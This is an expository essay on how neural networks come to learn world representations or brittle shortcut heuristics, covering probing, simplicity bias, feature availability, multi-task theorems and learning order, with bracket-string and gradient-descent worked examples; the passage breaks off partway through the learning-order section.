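# World representations and brittle heuristics in neural networks: when each is learned and how to tell them apart

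## What counts as a world representation, and what counts as a heuristic

A neural network can successfully predict how a system behaves, such as the next move in a board game or the next turn on a taxi route, in two ways. It can infer the facts about the system that determine what can happen next and predict from those, in which case researchers usually say it has a "world model". Or it can rely on cues that correlate with those facts in its training examples but may not elsewhere, which researchers usually call "shortcuts" or "heuristics".

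The idea of an inner model predates artificial intelligence. In 1943, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik imagined an organism that carries a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and uses it to try out alternatives before acting. The rival idea is a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of disconnected rules of thumb that give good answers in particular situations but don't form a consistent whole.

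The difference matters because two networks can score the same on every ordinary test but perform differently when conditions change. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a network that classified skin lesions in photographs as benign or malignant. In its training data, lesions photographed with a ruler were more often malignant, and the network had learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer. Another system played the video game Breakout very well, but its performance collapsed when researchers moved the paddle vertically by a few pixels.

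### Layers, activations and training data

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It turns an input into an output in stages called layers. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes the simplest design, in which each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by some of the parameters, adds other parameters, and puts each result through a fixed nonlinear function, most often one that turns negative numbers into zero. The numbers the layers produce between input and output are the network's activations. Training feeds the network examples, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce that error. After training, the parameters stay fixed and the activations still change with each input, so anything the network computes about a particular game or sentence must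 be in the activations.

Large language models are trained mostly on next-token prediction, as are many of the small models researchers build to study them. The input is a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or moves in a game, and the output is a probability for each token that could come next. A network trained this way on game transcripts receives only lists of moves, without any picture or description of the board.

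The training examples come from some source, such as one hospital's photographs, and that source is the training distribution. New inputs from the same source are in-distribution, and inputs from a different source are out-of-distribution. The usual test of a network uses examples held back at random from the training data, so it is in-distribution. Such a test can miss a network's reliance on the wrong feature, as Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved to other places, because it had learned the locations. Location was a proxy, meaning a feature that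 coincides with the relevant one in the training data but may not elsewhere.

### Two rules for a string of brackets

Strings that contain only opening and closing brackets give a smaller, exact example of the problem. To check whether such a string is properly nested, we can read it from left to right and keep a count that starts at zero, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket. The string is properly nested exactly when the count never falls below zero and ends at zero. A cruder rule checks only whether the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

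| String | Running count | Properly nested? | Equal numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | yes | yes |
| `(((` | 1, 2, 3 | no | no |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | no | yes |

Suppose the training data contain no strings like `())(`. Every training string then either passes both rules or fails both. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) built such a training set in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, with a million strings, half passing both rules and half failing both. Training responds to a rule only through its answers on the training strings, and the two rules give the same answers there, so their errors are identical by any measure. More data of the same kind cannot separate the rules, and neither can a held-back test set from the same source. Separating them requires strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a bad order.

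A trained network still gives a definite answer for `())(`, and the 270 networks that Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained did not all give the same one. When several functions fit the training data, which one a network learns depends on its inductive bias, the kind of function that its design and training procedure tend to produce. The mix of training examples matters too, even among strings on which the rules agree. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used the same task and changed the proportion of networks that learned each rule by modifying the training distribution.

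An environment's state is the set of facts that determine what can happen next. In a board game, the state is the position of every piece and whose turn it is. For a half-read bracket string, it is the current count of opening minus closing brackets and whether that count has ever gone negative. The equal-numbers rule uses only the count at the end. If the real task is to check nesting, this rule is a heuristic, because it gives right answers on familiar inputs without computing the state-based rule that holds for all inputs.

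### A definition that looks inside the network

The discussion so far concerns a network's answers, but most arguments about world models are about how the network reaches them, and the terms in those arguments have been used loosely. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) offers a definition that experimenters can test.

Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world W is the real living room. A camera turns the room into images X, and this observation is a function, α. The network is a function f from images to motor commands Y. Now cut the network at some layer and call the space of activations there Z. The part before the cut is f₁, the part after it is f₂, and the whole network is f = f₂∘f₁, which means "apply f₁, then f₂". The network contains a world model M if there are two further functions. One, φ, reduces the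 real room to a simplified description, say a floor plan with the robot's position marked. The other, g, reads a description off the activations. The two have to agree:

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every state w of the world.

A world representation is an internal encoding from which a simple function g can recover the state of the world, or a stated simplification φ of that state. Both g and φ must belong to classes of simple functions fixed in advance. Otherwise the definition would be empty, since one could pick any g and call its output a model. If g were very elaborate, its success would be little evidence about the network, because g might be computing the state itself. In practice, g is usually a linear function, which is a weighted sum of activations, and φ may be any function a person can readily state.

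Anyone can compute φ exactly for brackets and board games. Nobody can write down W for a language model that reads about people and places, and φ often stands for human labellers' judgments instead. This is the main reason most of the evidence comes from small models with a known ground truth, and why their results do not necessarily apply to large models.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg then add conditions to exclude trivial cases. They call a world model *learned* if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. In the bracket strings, the final count is a weighted sum of the input, with plus one for each opening bracket and minus one for each closing one, so finding it in the activations doesn't show that the network has learned anything. But for strings of three brackets or more, no weighted sum of the input gives the lowest value that the running count reaches, so a network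 that encodes this value linearly must have computed something. They also give a less obvious example. Tables of which words occur near which others already contain rough linear models of geography and social relations, so a map of the world inside a language model may already have been present in the text.

A world model is *emergent* if no simple function could read it from the output either. If a network is trained to label reviews as positive or negative, its internal encoding of sentiment is not emergent, because the task requires it. In the bracket task, the lowest count meets this condition, because the output "not nested" doesn't show whether the count fell to −1 or to −4.

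The last condition is that the world model is *causal*, meaning that the later part of the network, f₂, depends on it. In the complete version, M determines the whole output, meaning there is a function φ₂ from M to Y such that f₂ = φ₂∘g. A network that outputs "nested" exactly when the lowest count is at least zero and the final count is zero would meet this standard, with those two numbers as its M. For larger systems, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require only that M determine some aspect of the output. Their example is a network that earlier researchers had trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which the value of a single unit tracked the reviewer's sentiment. Holding that unit at zero made the network write negative continuations and holding it at one made it write positive ones, though the unit did not determine the next character.

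A lookup table is the standard example of success without a world representation. A program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe by storing each possible sequence of moves next to the resulting board. It would never make a mistake, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg find it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. It fails the emergence condition because its output is the board. If the program output a list of legal moves instead, the problem would be with g. The program's only internal state is the number of the matching row, so g would need a separate entry for every row to turn those numbers into boards. That would make g a second lookup table, and a g fitted to half the rows would be useless on the other half. Perfect behaviour cannot show that a program isn't a lookup table, because a table can reproduce any function with finitely many inputs. But a table cannot go beyond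 its entries. As Yetman (2025) observes in *Representation in large language models*, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12.

Other writers set a higher standard for a world model. The computer scientist Jacob Andreas, whose scale Mitchell reports, ranks models by the questions they could be used to answer. From lowest to highest, they are a lookup table, a static map, an orrery (a moving mechanical model of the planets), and a simulator that can predict what would happen if the Sun were heavier. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, count the rules by which states change as part of a world model, and argue that even a model with these rules falls short of human understanding. The definition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg corresponds to the static map, so it is a weak standard, though researchers can check whether a network meets it.

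### Two meanings of "causal"

So far, "causal" has described a feature's effect on the network's output, but much of the literature uses it for a feature's role in the environment. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) uses it in this second sense and proves that if an agent stays close to the best possible performance across a large enough set of changes in its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. Success at new tasks requires less causal knowledge, and *General agents contain world models* (2025) points out that an agent can succeed at them without knowing how two variables of the environment influence each other at the same moment.

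The ruler in the skin photographs illustrates the difference between the two meanings. Painting it out may well change the network's output but does not change whether the lesion is malignant, so the ruler is a cause of the output but not of the disease. This is normal for a predictor. *Estimation of interventional effects of features on prediction* (2017) uses causal graphs to show that every variable a predictor takes as input is a direct cause of the prediction, even if the variable is an effect of the thing predicted. For example, smoke causes a fire detector's alarm, though fire causes the smoke. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) therefore warns against inferring causes in the world from a model that merely exploits associations.

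A network can also contain an accurate representation of the world without using it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg imagine a layer with two parts, Z₁ and Z₂. Z₁ accurately models exactly the features that govern the environment, but the rest of the network takes its input only from Z₂, so the model in Z₁ has no effect on the output. They do not think this is far-fetched, because with thousands of activations to combine, some weighted sum will probably match some simple aspect of the world by chance.

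### Three questions

Suppose, then, that a network classifies every training string and every held-back string correctly. Three things about it are still unknown.

To test whether the state is encoded, researchers train a probe, a small and usually linear model that predicts a chosen quantity, here the lowest running count, from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the quantity is decodable. To test whether the network uses the encoding, they make a causal intervention, changing the activations mid-computation so that they encode a different count. If the verdict changes as it should, the encoding is causally used. To test whether that use persists when the inputs change, they run a distribution-shift test, which compares behaviour on inputs that differ from the training data in a chosen respect, such as equal numbers in a bad order.

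Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A network could compute the lowest count and still base its output on the total. It could use the running count correctly in strings of up to forty brackets but fail to track it in longer ones. A large enough lookup table that included strings like `())(` would pass that distribution-shift test without encoding the count.

Philosophers and neuroscientists have drawn similar lines. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish internal states that carry information, states that carry useful information in a usable format, and states that the system actually uses. They note that fields differ in which of these they call a "representation". On their account, linear decoding shows only that information is available for use. Yetman has a stricter account, in which an internal state represents a feature if it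 carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state is part of the mechanism behind that behaviour. He offers these conditions as jointly sufficient and leaves open whether all are necessary. For experimental work, it seems better to treat robustness as a separate question. If the definition requires robustness, a network that uses the state on familiar inputs but loses it on others has to count as having no representation, which obscures the interesting difference in how it handles the two kinds of input.

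### Hard cases

An encoding can discard some of the state and still be a good world representation, if it keeps everything a specified task requires. Baker and colleagues use two terms from machine learning: an encoding is sufficient if it keeps everything in the input that matters to the task, and minimal if it keeps nothing else. For example, once the running count of a bracket string drops below zero, no later brackets can balance it. A network that checks whether strings balance could therefore represent `())(` and `)))(((` identically, recording only that they have failed, without losing any information that affects its answer.

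The proviso matters when the task is changed to continuing a nested string one bracket at a time. A count of 1 and a count of 4 are different states, but both allow either kind of bracket next, so they have the same legal-move set, the set of next moves that a state permits. An encoding of whether the count is zero is enough to predict this set. It is not enough to predict the set one move later, because after a closing bracket the first string has a count of zero and allows only an opening bracket, while the second still allows either kind.

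A map can also have errors that don't affect its user's success. Yetman imagines a map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else incorrectly. A driver who keeps to the highways does as well with it as with a perfect map. It is sensible to conclude that the map represents the highway network but misrepresents the side streets, and that success on the highways is no evidence of accuracy on the side streets.

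A system can also encode a correct state but use it badly. Another of Yetman's drivers has an accurate map but gets lost because he turns right only half the times the map calls for it. Baker and colleagues make a similar point with glasses whose prisms flip the image that enters the eyes. Information about where an object is still reaches the wearer's brain, but at first the wearer may reach to the left for something on the right. Failure alone is therefore poor evidence that a network lacks a world representation. Networks may often use correct states imperfectly. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg allow their equations to hold only approximately, and accept that a network may combine a world model with assorted heuristics, as earlier studies had reported of a network trained on the board game Othello. Whether a network uses a representation is then a matter of degree.

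The most awkward case is a proxy that never fails. Suppose a network only ever receives strings of a opening brackets followed by b closing ones. The running count rises to a and then falls to a − b, so it ends at zero without going below it if a = b, and ends at a nonzero value otherwise. For these strings, "equal numbers" and "properly nested" are therefore the same property, and the equal-numbers rule is no more a heuristic than the nesting rule is. It becomes a heuristic once the inputs include strings such as `())(`, which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not properly nested.

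Calling a rule a "heuristic" therefore always requires specifying a range of inputs. Baker and colleagues imagine that the part of the human brain that responds to faces responds in the same way to electrical outlets, which can look like faces. One could say that it correctly detects "faces or outlets". It makes mistakes only if its job is to find people, and even then it would make none in a house without outlets. Yetman takes the same view of a language model that judged one sentence to follow from another whenever the two shared their words. That rule works on many common datasets but fails on one built to defeat it. The data do not determine which range is the right one. Geirhos and colleagues put the choice of the intended rule "in the eye of the beholder", and the choice depends on what the network is for. Comparing the totals of opening and closing brackets is enough for a network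 that only ever sees opening brackets followed by closing ones, but it can fail for a network that has to check computer code, where a stray closing bracket can come first.

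## Simplicity: which features networks prefer

Much of a network's inductive bias appears to be simplicity bias, a tendency to learn simple functions or features. This bias helps explain why networks with enough parameters to memorise their training data often learn a general rule instead. Researchers also use it to explain why networks rely on shortcuts. The bias can lead a network to represent either the state of its environment or a proxy for it, depending on which is simpler, and that depends on what "simple" means.

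### Measures of simplicity

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists seven definitions of a simple feature from earlier work and expects them to agree in most practical cases. But they can rank the same functions differently, as an example with three bits shows. Each bit, x₁, x₂ or x₃, is +1 or −1, and so is the output. The majority function outputs whichever value at least two of the bits have. Three common measures of its simplicity are:

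- **Linear pieces.** The eight possible inputs are the corners of a cube. This measure counts the flat pieces that a boundary needs in order to separate the corners with output +1 from those with output −1. Majority needs one, the plane x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 0.
- **Sensitivity.** This is the average number of bits in a random input that would change the output if we flipped them one at a time. Flipping a bit changes the majority only when the other two bits disagree, which happens half the time, so the sensitivity is 3 × ½ = 1.5.
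- **Fourier degree.** There is exactly one way to write any function of such bits as a weighted sum of products of bits. The degree is the number of bits in the largest product. Majority equals ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃, so its degree is 3.

| Function | Formula | Linear pieces | Sensitivity | Fourier degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first bit | x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Do the first two bits agree? | x₁x₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
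| Majority | ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Parity | x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Majority is simpler than the agreement of two bits by number of linear pieces or by sensitivity, but more complex by degree. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) uses another measure, the number of directions in input space that the output depends on. By this measure all four functions are equally simple, because each depends on a single sum of bits, including parity, which can be computed from x₁ + x₂ + x₃ alone.

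Availability is how easily a network can extract a feature from its input. It differs from simplicity because it depends on how the input presents the feature. Suppose the input repeats the first bit a hundred times and contains the second bit once. "Copy the first bit" and "copy the second bit" are equally simple functions of the bits, but the first bit is more available.

### Networks that ignore complex features

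*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed how strong the bias could be, using data in which any single feature was enough to classify every example correctly. It measured a feature's simplicity by how many linear pieces a decision boundary needed to separate the classes using that feature alone. One dataset had fifty features. For one feature, a single threshold separated the two classes. For each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four thresholds.

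To find which features a trained network used, they scrambled a feature by giving each example that feature's value from another randomly chosen example. This keeps the feature's overall distribution but breaks its connection with the answer. They then measured AUC, which describes how well a network's scores separate the classes (0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect). Scrambling the simple feature reduced the AUC to 0.5, while scrambling all the complex features left it at 1.0. The result was the same with 249 complex features and one simple one.

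The networks were able to learn the complex features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples used the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy. Likewise, on images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck, four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

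Networks can rely on a simple feature even when complex ones are more accurate. In another dataset, the simple feature gave the right answer for only 95% of examples, while each complex feature gave it for all of them. Networks still used only the simple feature and were right about 95% of the time on new data from the same source. Tuning the learning rate and other training settings did not help.

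Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer (nonlinear units between input and output), but only for a very specific dataset. Morwani and colleagues extended it to a broad range of datasets in which the features are independent of one another within each class. They proved that, under some technical conditions, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer comes to depend on the one feature that separates the classes linearly, no matter how many nonlinear features would also work. They also found that networks trained on real photographs depended on only a few directions in the input, even though the remaining directions contained enough information to classify the images well.

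### Predictivity and availability

These experiments varied how complex a feature was. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) instead varied a feature's availability, which is how prominent it is in the input. They separated availability from predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the right answer.

Each of their artificial examples began with two numbers, a "core" feature and a "shortcut" feature. The sign of the core feature matched the correct class 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut matched it at most that often. The researchers multiplied each number by an amplification factor, turned it into a vector along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and added the two vectors to make the network's input. Raising a feature's amplification makes it more available but no more predictive.

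The best possible classifier for such data uses both features, so some reliance on the shortcut is reasonable. Hermann and colleagues therefore defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the best possible classifier. When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied too much on the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied mainly on it even if it was less predictive. Linear networks showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to create it, and more layers increased it.

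A mathematical analysis of very wide networks with one hidden layer gives the same contrast. In a linear network, a difference in amplification does not make the network more sensitive to either feature. A network of ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero, is more sensitive to the feature with the larger aμ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero. μ grows with predictivity, from about 1.04 at 85% to about 1.28 at 90%. By this formula, the ReLU network is more sensitive to an 85% shortcut than to a 90% core feature once the shortcut's amplification is more than about 1.24 times as large. The derivation assumes tightly clustered classes and approximates the effect of the ReLU units, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact threshold.

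Hermann and colleagues then trained an image network to tell water birds from land birds. The bird indicated the right answer in 99% of the training images, and they varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images with a conflicting background fell much more than it would for the best possible classifier. Making the background smaller or removing its colour improved accuracy on these images. The background therefore influenced the network more than its predictivity justified, partly because it filled so much of the image.

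### When inputs are noisy

Noise in the training inputs can also lead a network to learn a function simpler than the true one. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied this in transformers, the type of network behind large language models. They computed the correct answer from a string of bits, flipped each bit with probability p, and trained the network to predict the answer from the corrupted string. They then tested it on clean strings.

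Noise can change which function gives the best predictions. Suppose the true rule is "answer yes if both bits are 1", and noise flips each bit 30% of the time. If the network receives two 1s, the chance that both were originally 1 is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the best prediction is "no" for every input. Always answering "no" is right 75% of the time, slightly more often than applying the true rule to the noisy bits, and has zero sensitivity.

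The same tends to happen with larger functions, because the best prediction for a noisy string is a weighted vote among the clean strings that could have produced it. For a random function of n bits, with n large, the average sensitivity is n/2. Peters and colleagues show that the average sensitivity of the best predictor from noisy inputs is approximately

(n/π) · arccos[2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²)].

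With 20% noise, this is about 0.34n.

Transformers trained on 3,200 random functions, each depending on five to eight bits, typically came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings but failed to learn the rule that was correct for clean ones. They did learn parity and the majority of an odd number of bits, but these functions are unusual because applying them to a noisy string already gives the best prediction of their answer on the clean string.

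So far, the failure may be explainable without simplicity bias, since a network that only minimised its errors on the noisy data would also learn the wrong function. Peters and colleagues therefore constructed a function for which the true rule and a much less sensitive alternative were almost equally accurate on noisy strings. Transformers learned the simpler alternative. When the researchers added a penalty for low sensitivity to the training objective, transformers could learn the true rule, though only for a narrow range of penalty strengths. This is better evidence that the bias itself contributed. However, the effects mostly required high rates of noise, and the noise affected each bit independently, unlike most errors in natural text.

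Paren compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons, the simple layered networks described earlier, on parity functions of different lengths. The transformers handled noise better but long parities worse. In one experiment, the data contained five short features that were each right 60% of the time and one longer feature that was always right. With 8,000 training examples, both kinds of network fitted the training data almost perfectly, but in most versions of the experiment they had difficulty using the reliable feature once it spanned ten or more bits. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the perceptrons improved, while the transformers often got worse. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so design alone may not explain these differences, but the results do show that the strength of the bias can vary considerably between networks.

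### The argument for brittle proxies

These results suggest a general argument for expecting networks to learn proxies:

1. Training favours simple functions.
2. The proxy is simpler than the state.
3. The training data do not separate the proxy from the state.
4. So the network learns the proxy.

The argument works only if "simple" has the same meaning throughout. For example, evidence that transformers favour functions with low sensitivity supports the conclusion only if the proxy has lower sensitivity than the state-based rule. It isn't enough for the proxy to seem simpler to a person.

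Experiments and proofs both give good support to the idea that training generally favours simple functions, but this tendency depends on the network and the training procedure. Hermann and colleagues found little shortcut bias in linear networks. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks to classify coloured digits, with colour as the shortcut. Using fewer examples for each parameter update reduced the networks' reliance on colour, although it changed neither the images nor the simplicity of the two features. Adding random noise to the images increased that reliance.

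The proxy is often simpler than the state. For example, a ruler in a photograph is probably easier to detect than the signs of a malignant lesion. The case of the bracket strings is less clear, but the equal-numbers rule seems simpler than the nesting rule, since a program for it can skip one of the two checks that nesting requires.

Sensitivity gives the opposite ranking. Treat each bracket in a string of length 2m as a bit. If a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, flipping any one bracket makes the numbers unequal, so the string fails both rules. The sensitivity of each rule is therefore proportional to the number of strings that pass it. Only one in every m + 1 strings with equal numbers is properly nested, so the equal-numbers rule is m + 1 times as sensitive as the nesting rule. For strings of four brackets, the equal-numbers rule has a sensitivity of 3 and the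 nesting rule has a sensitivity of 1. The rules tie on the other measures, as both have two linear pieces and a Fourier degree of 4. A bias towards low sensitivity would favour the nesting rule, while a bias towards short programs would favour the equal-numbers rule. This may be part of why we cannot predict from simplicity alone which rule a network will learn from ambiguous bracket strings.

**Do the training data fail to separate them?** That bracket dataset was designed not to separate them. In most natural datasets, a proxy sometimes gives the wrong answer, so the question is whether these exceptions are common enough to matter. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to calculate this. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training answers in as few bits as possible. Describing a rule takes L bits, and describing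 the answers using that rule takes another D bits per example, with D larger when the rule's predictions are worse. For N examples, the total is L + ND bits.

If the state-based rule is longer but more accurate, it becomes the cheaper one when N exceeds

(L_state − L_proxy) / (D_proxy − D_state).

Suppose one rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than another but saves 0.1 bits per example in encoding the data. After 10,000 examples, the total length of rule and data is shorter with the longer rule. If the two rules fit the training data equally well, the longer rule saves nothing per example, so its total stays longer however much similar data is added.

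Marty and colleagues tested this on images of coloured digits, where the task was to tell small digits from large ones. The digit's shape was the reliable feature and its colour was the simple proxy. As predicted, networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had more. The predicted and observed points at which networks switched had a correlation of 0.976 across all the experiments, including some with a different unreliable feature. However, the researchers estimated a rule's length from how many examples a network needed to learn it, so their measure of simplicity already reflects how networks learn. The high correlation shows that this measure predicts which features networks prefer, but not that simplicity in some independent sense causes the preference.

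The other unreliable feature was a watermark, and here simplicity bias had the opposite effect: it favoured the digit's shape, which was more reliable. The watermarks predicted the answer better than shape did, but using them required memorising many arbitrary patterns. Networks relied on shape when trained on a moderate amount of data, but with more data they switched to the watermarks, which would be useless on images from a new source.

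The argument is therefore sound when its premises hold, but none of them holds in general. Shah and colleagues also show that counterexamples to a proxy don't guarantee that a network will stop using it. Their networks had enough data to learn the complex features alone, yet still relied on a simple feature that could classify only 95% of the examples correctly.

### The objection from many tasks

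The argument above is about a network with one task. But a network that predicts the next move in a game or the next word in a text has to answer many questions about the same situation. Working out the situation once may be simpler than using a separate shortcut for every question. *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) turns this idea into a theorem, which is the strongest objection to the claim that simplicity leads to proxies.

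Zhang and colleagues model the state as d hidden bits, z₁ to z_d. An invertible function converts these into the observed input, x, which has at least as many bits. The input therefore contains all the information in the state, but possibly in a scrambled form. Each task is a function of x. A network can solve every task directly from x, or first compute a shared representation Φ(x) of d bits and then apply a further function to it for each task. They assume that training finds a solution that minimizes the sum of the Fourier degrees of all the functions it uses.

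For a single task, computing a representation first never gives a lower total degree than solving the task directly, which agrees with the argument for proxies. With many tasks, the network computes the representation only once. This adds at most d² to the total degree, because each of the representation's d bits has degree at most d. With ten hidden bits, it adds at most 100. If the representation lowers the degree of each task by two, it reduces the total once there are more than fifty tasks.

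This explains why a network might learn some shared representation, but not why it would learn the true state. Suppose a network could represent two hidden bits as either (z₁, z₂) or (z₁, z₁z₂). Both contain all the information. A task whose answer is z₂ has degree 1 with the first representation and degree 2 with the second, because the network has to multiply the two bits it has. For a task whose answer is z₁z₂, the degrees are reversed. Zhang and colleagues prove that if all possible tasks are equally likely, every representation that keeps all the information has the same average degree.

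The representations no longer tie when tasks that are simple functions of the true state are more common. The main theorem assumes that we generate each task by choosing a maximum degree k from 1 to d, where every value has a nonzero probability, and then choosing at random among all functions of the state with degree k or less. In the limit of infinitely many tasks, the simplest representation is the true hidden bits, possibly reordered and with some signs flipped. A linear probe could then read each hidden bit from the representation.

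The proof divides the total complexity by the number of tasks. The representation's own complexity is counted only once, so with many tasks it becomes negligible, and only the average degree of the functions applied to the representation matters. Any representation that can solve all the tasks must be a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Relabelling turns each function of the state into another function, and never turns two different functions into the same one. The set of functions with degree k or less therefore stays the same size after relabelling. If any of the relabelled functions fall outside the original set, they have degrees above k and replace functions with degrees of k or less. Relabelling therefore cannot lower the average degree. When k is 1, it leaves the average unchanged only if each new bit is one of the original bits or its opposite. Since tasks of degree 1 sometimes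 occur, every other relabelling raises the average degree.

### How far the theorem reaches

The result depends on the network's architecture. Fourier degree uses products of bits as the building blocks of functions, but other building blocks may be simpler for a real network. Zhang and colleagues prove that the theorem still holds if these have the same degrees as the products they replace, and that for some other building blocks, the simplest representation is a scrambled version of the state.

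In their experiments, a network of ReLU units closely fitted a quadratic or cubic curve within the range of its training data, but it did so with straight segments and went wrong outside that range. When the researchers replaced half the ReLU units with units that either squared their input or left it unchanged, the networks extrapolated much better. A similar change helped transformers predict the paths of thrown and colliding objects with new speeds and sizes, though the original transformers had also fitted their training data almost perfectly. These experiments were small, but they show that a suitable architecture can make the correct rule easier to learn.

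The theorem also requires some tasks whose answer is one of the hidden bits. Zhang and colleagues note that such tasks are extremely rare when there are many hidden bits, and they conjecture that the theorem often holds without them. Until someone proves this, the result doesn't fully cover the most interesting kind of world model, the "emergent" kind that no simple function could recover from the network's output.

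More importantly, the theorem assumes that every combination of hidden bits can occur in the training data and that the network solves every task perfectly. Under these conditions, no proxy can match the state in training but fail elsewhere, because any combination that would expose it can occur in training. If one hidden bit indicates a malignant lesion and another indicates a ruler, the theorem requires some photographs of malignant lesions without rulers and some of benign lesions with them. The theorem therefore describes how a network represents the state when its answers are correct. It doesn't show that a network will learn the state when a proxy always matches the state in the training data.

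A second theorem does cover new situations. It concerns a parity task in which the training examples include only states with a limited number of bits equal to −1. The simplest direct solution fails on the full range of states, while a solution built on the true hidden bits makes no errors, provided that those bits make the task sufficiently simpler. But the theorem assumes that the network has already recovered the hidden bits, so it shows why a world representation would be useful without showing that the restricted data would produce one.

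### When the state is the simpler solution

The theorem and the experiments suggest that the number and variety of tasks strongly affect whether a network learns a world representation. A network that only labels lesions as benign or malignant gains little from a detailed representation of the lesion if a ruler in the image almost always predicts the label. A network that predicts every legal move in a board game has to determine whether each square is a legal move, which always depends on the same board position. Tracking that position may well be simpler than learning separate shortcuts for each square. Predicting the next word in varied text also involves many tasks, but nobody can list the hidden variables or check how often each combination occurs, so the theorem gives only a loose reason to expect world representations in large language models.

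The structure of the state also matters. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences generated by five hidden processes. Each token combined the outputs of all five, with no labels for the separate parts. Tracking every combination of the processes' states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take only ten. When the processes were independent, the transformers used about ten dimensions, and this simpler representation lost no information useful for prediction.

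Shai and colleagues then made the processes depend on one another in ways that tracking each one separately could not capture. The transformers still began by representing them separately, which made their predictions worse, and only gradually added dimensions to represent the connections. A simplicity bias can therefore lead a network to first learn an approximation of the state that leaves out how its parts interact.

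The true rule can be simpler than the alternatives even when the training data is incomplete. Paren's networks learned a parity function of 16 bits perfectly from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the 65,536 possible strings. They could have memorised the examples, but the general rule was easier to learn. A network is more likely to learn the proxy when the proxy is short, prominent in the input and almost always right, and when few of the network's other tasks would benefit from computing the state.

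Training on many tasks doesn't guarantee a complete representation either, because a network gains nothing from distinctions that none of its tasks require. If no task depends on the difference between bracket counts of 1 and 4, for example, a simplicity bias would favour a representation that merges them.

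## Learning order: what is learned first and what it leaves behind

Networks learn some features before others. Training adjusts the parameters according to the error that remains, so a feature learned early changes what is left to learn. It can delay or prevent the learning of a second feature. Even when a network computes both, the order in which it learned them can affect how strongly its activations encode each one.

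### Two features and one error

A simple example is a network that predicts a number as the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Every example in one class has x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1 and a target of 1. The other class has the same numbers with minus signs. Either feature alone is enough to fit the data, but x₁ has three times the magnitude of x₂.

Both weights start at zero. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes each weight by a small constant times the error times the feature's value. If the constant is 0.05, the first step raises w₁ by 0.15 and w₂ by 0.05. In the first class, x₁ then contributes 0.45 to the prediction and x₂ contributes 0.05, which halves the error, so each step is half as large as the one before.

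| Steps | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.075 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.7875 | 0.0875 | 0.125 |
| Limit | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

The contribution of x₂ would eventually reach 1 without x₁, but here it never passes 0.1 because x₁ removes most of the error that would have increased w₂. If the two features later disagree, with x₁ = −3 and x₂ = 1, the network predicts −0.8, which has the same sign as x₁.

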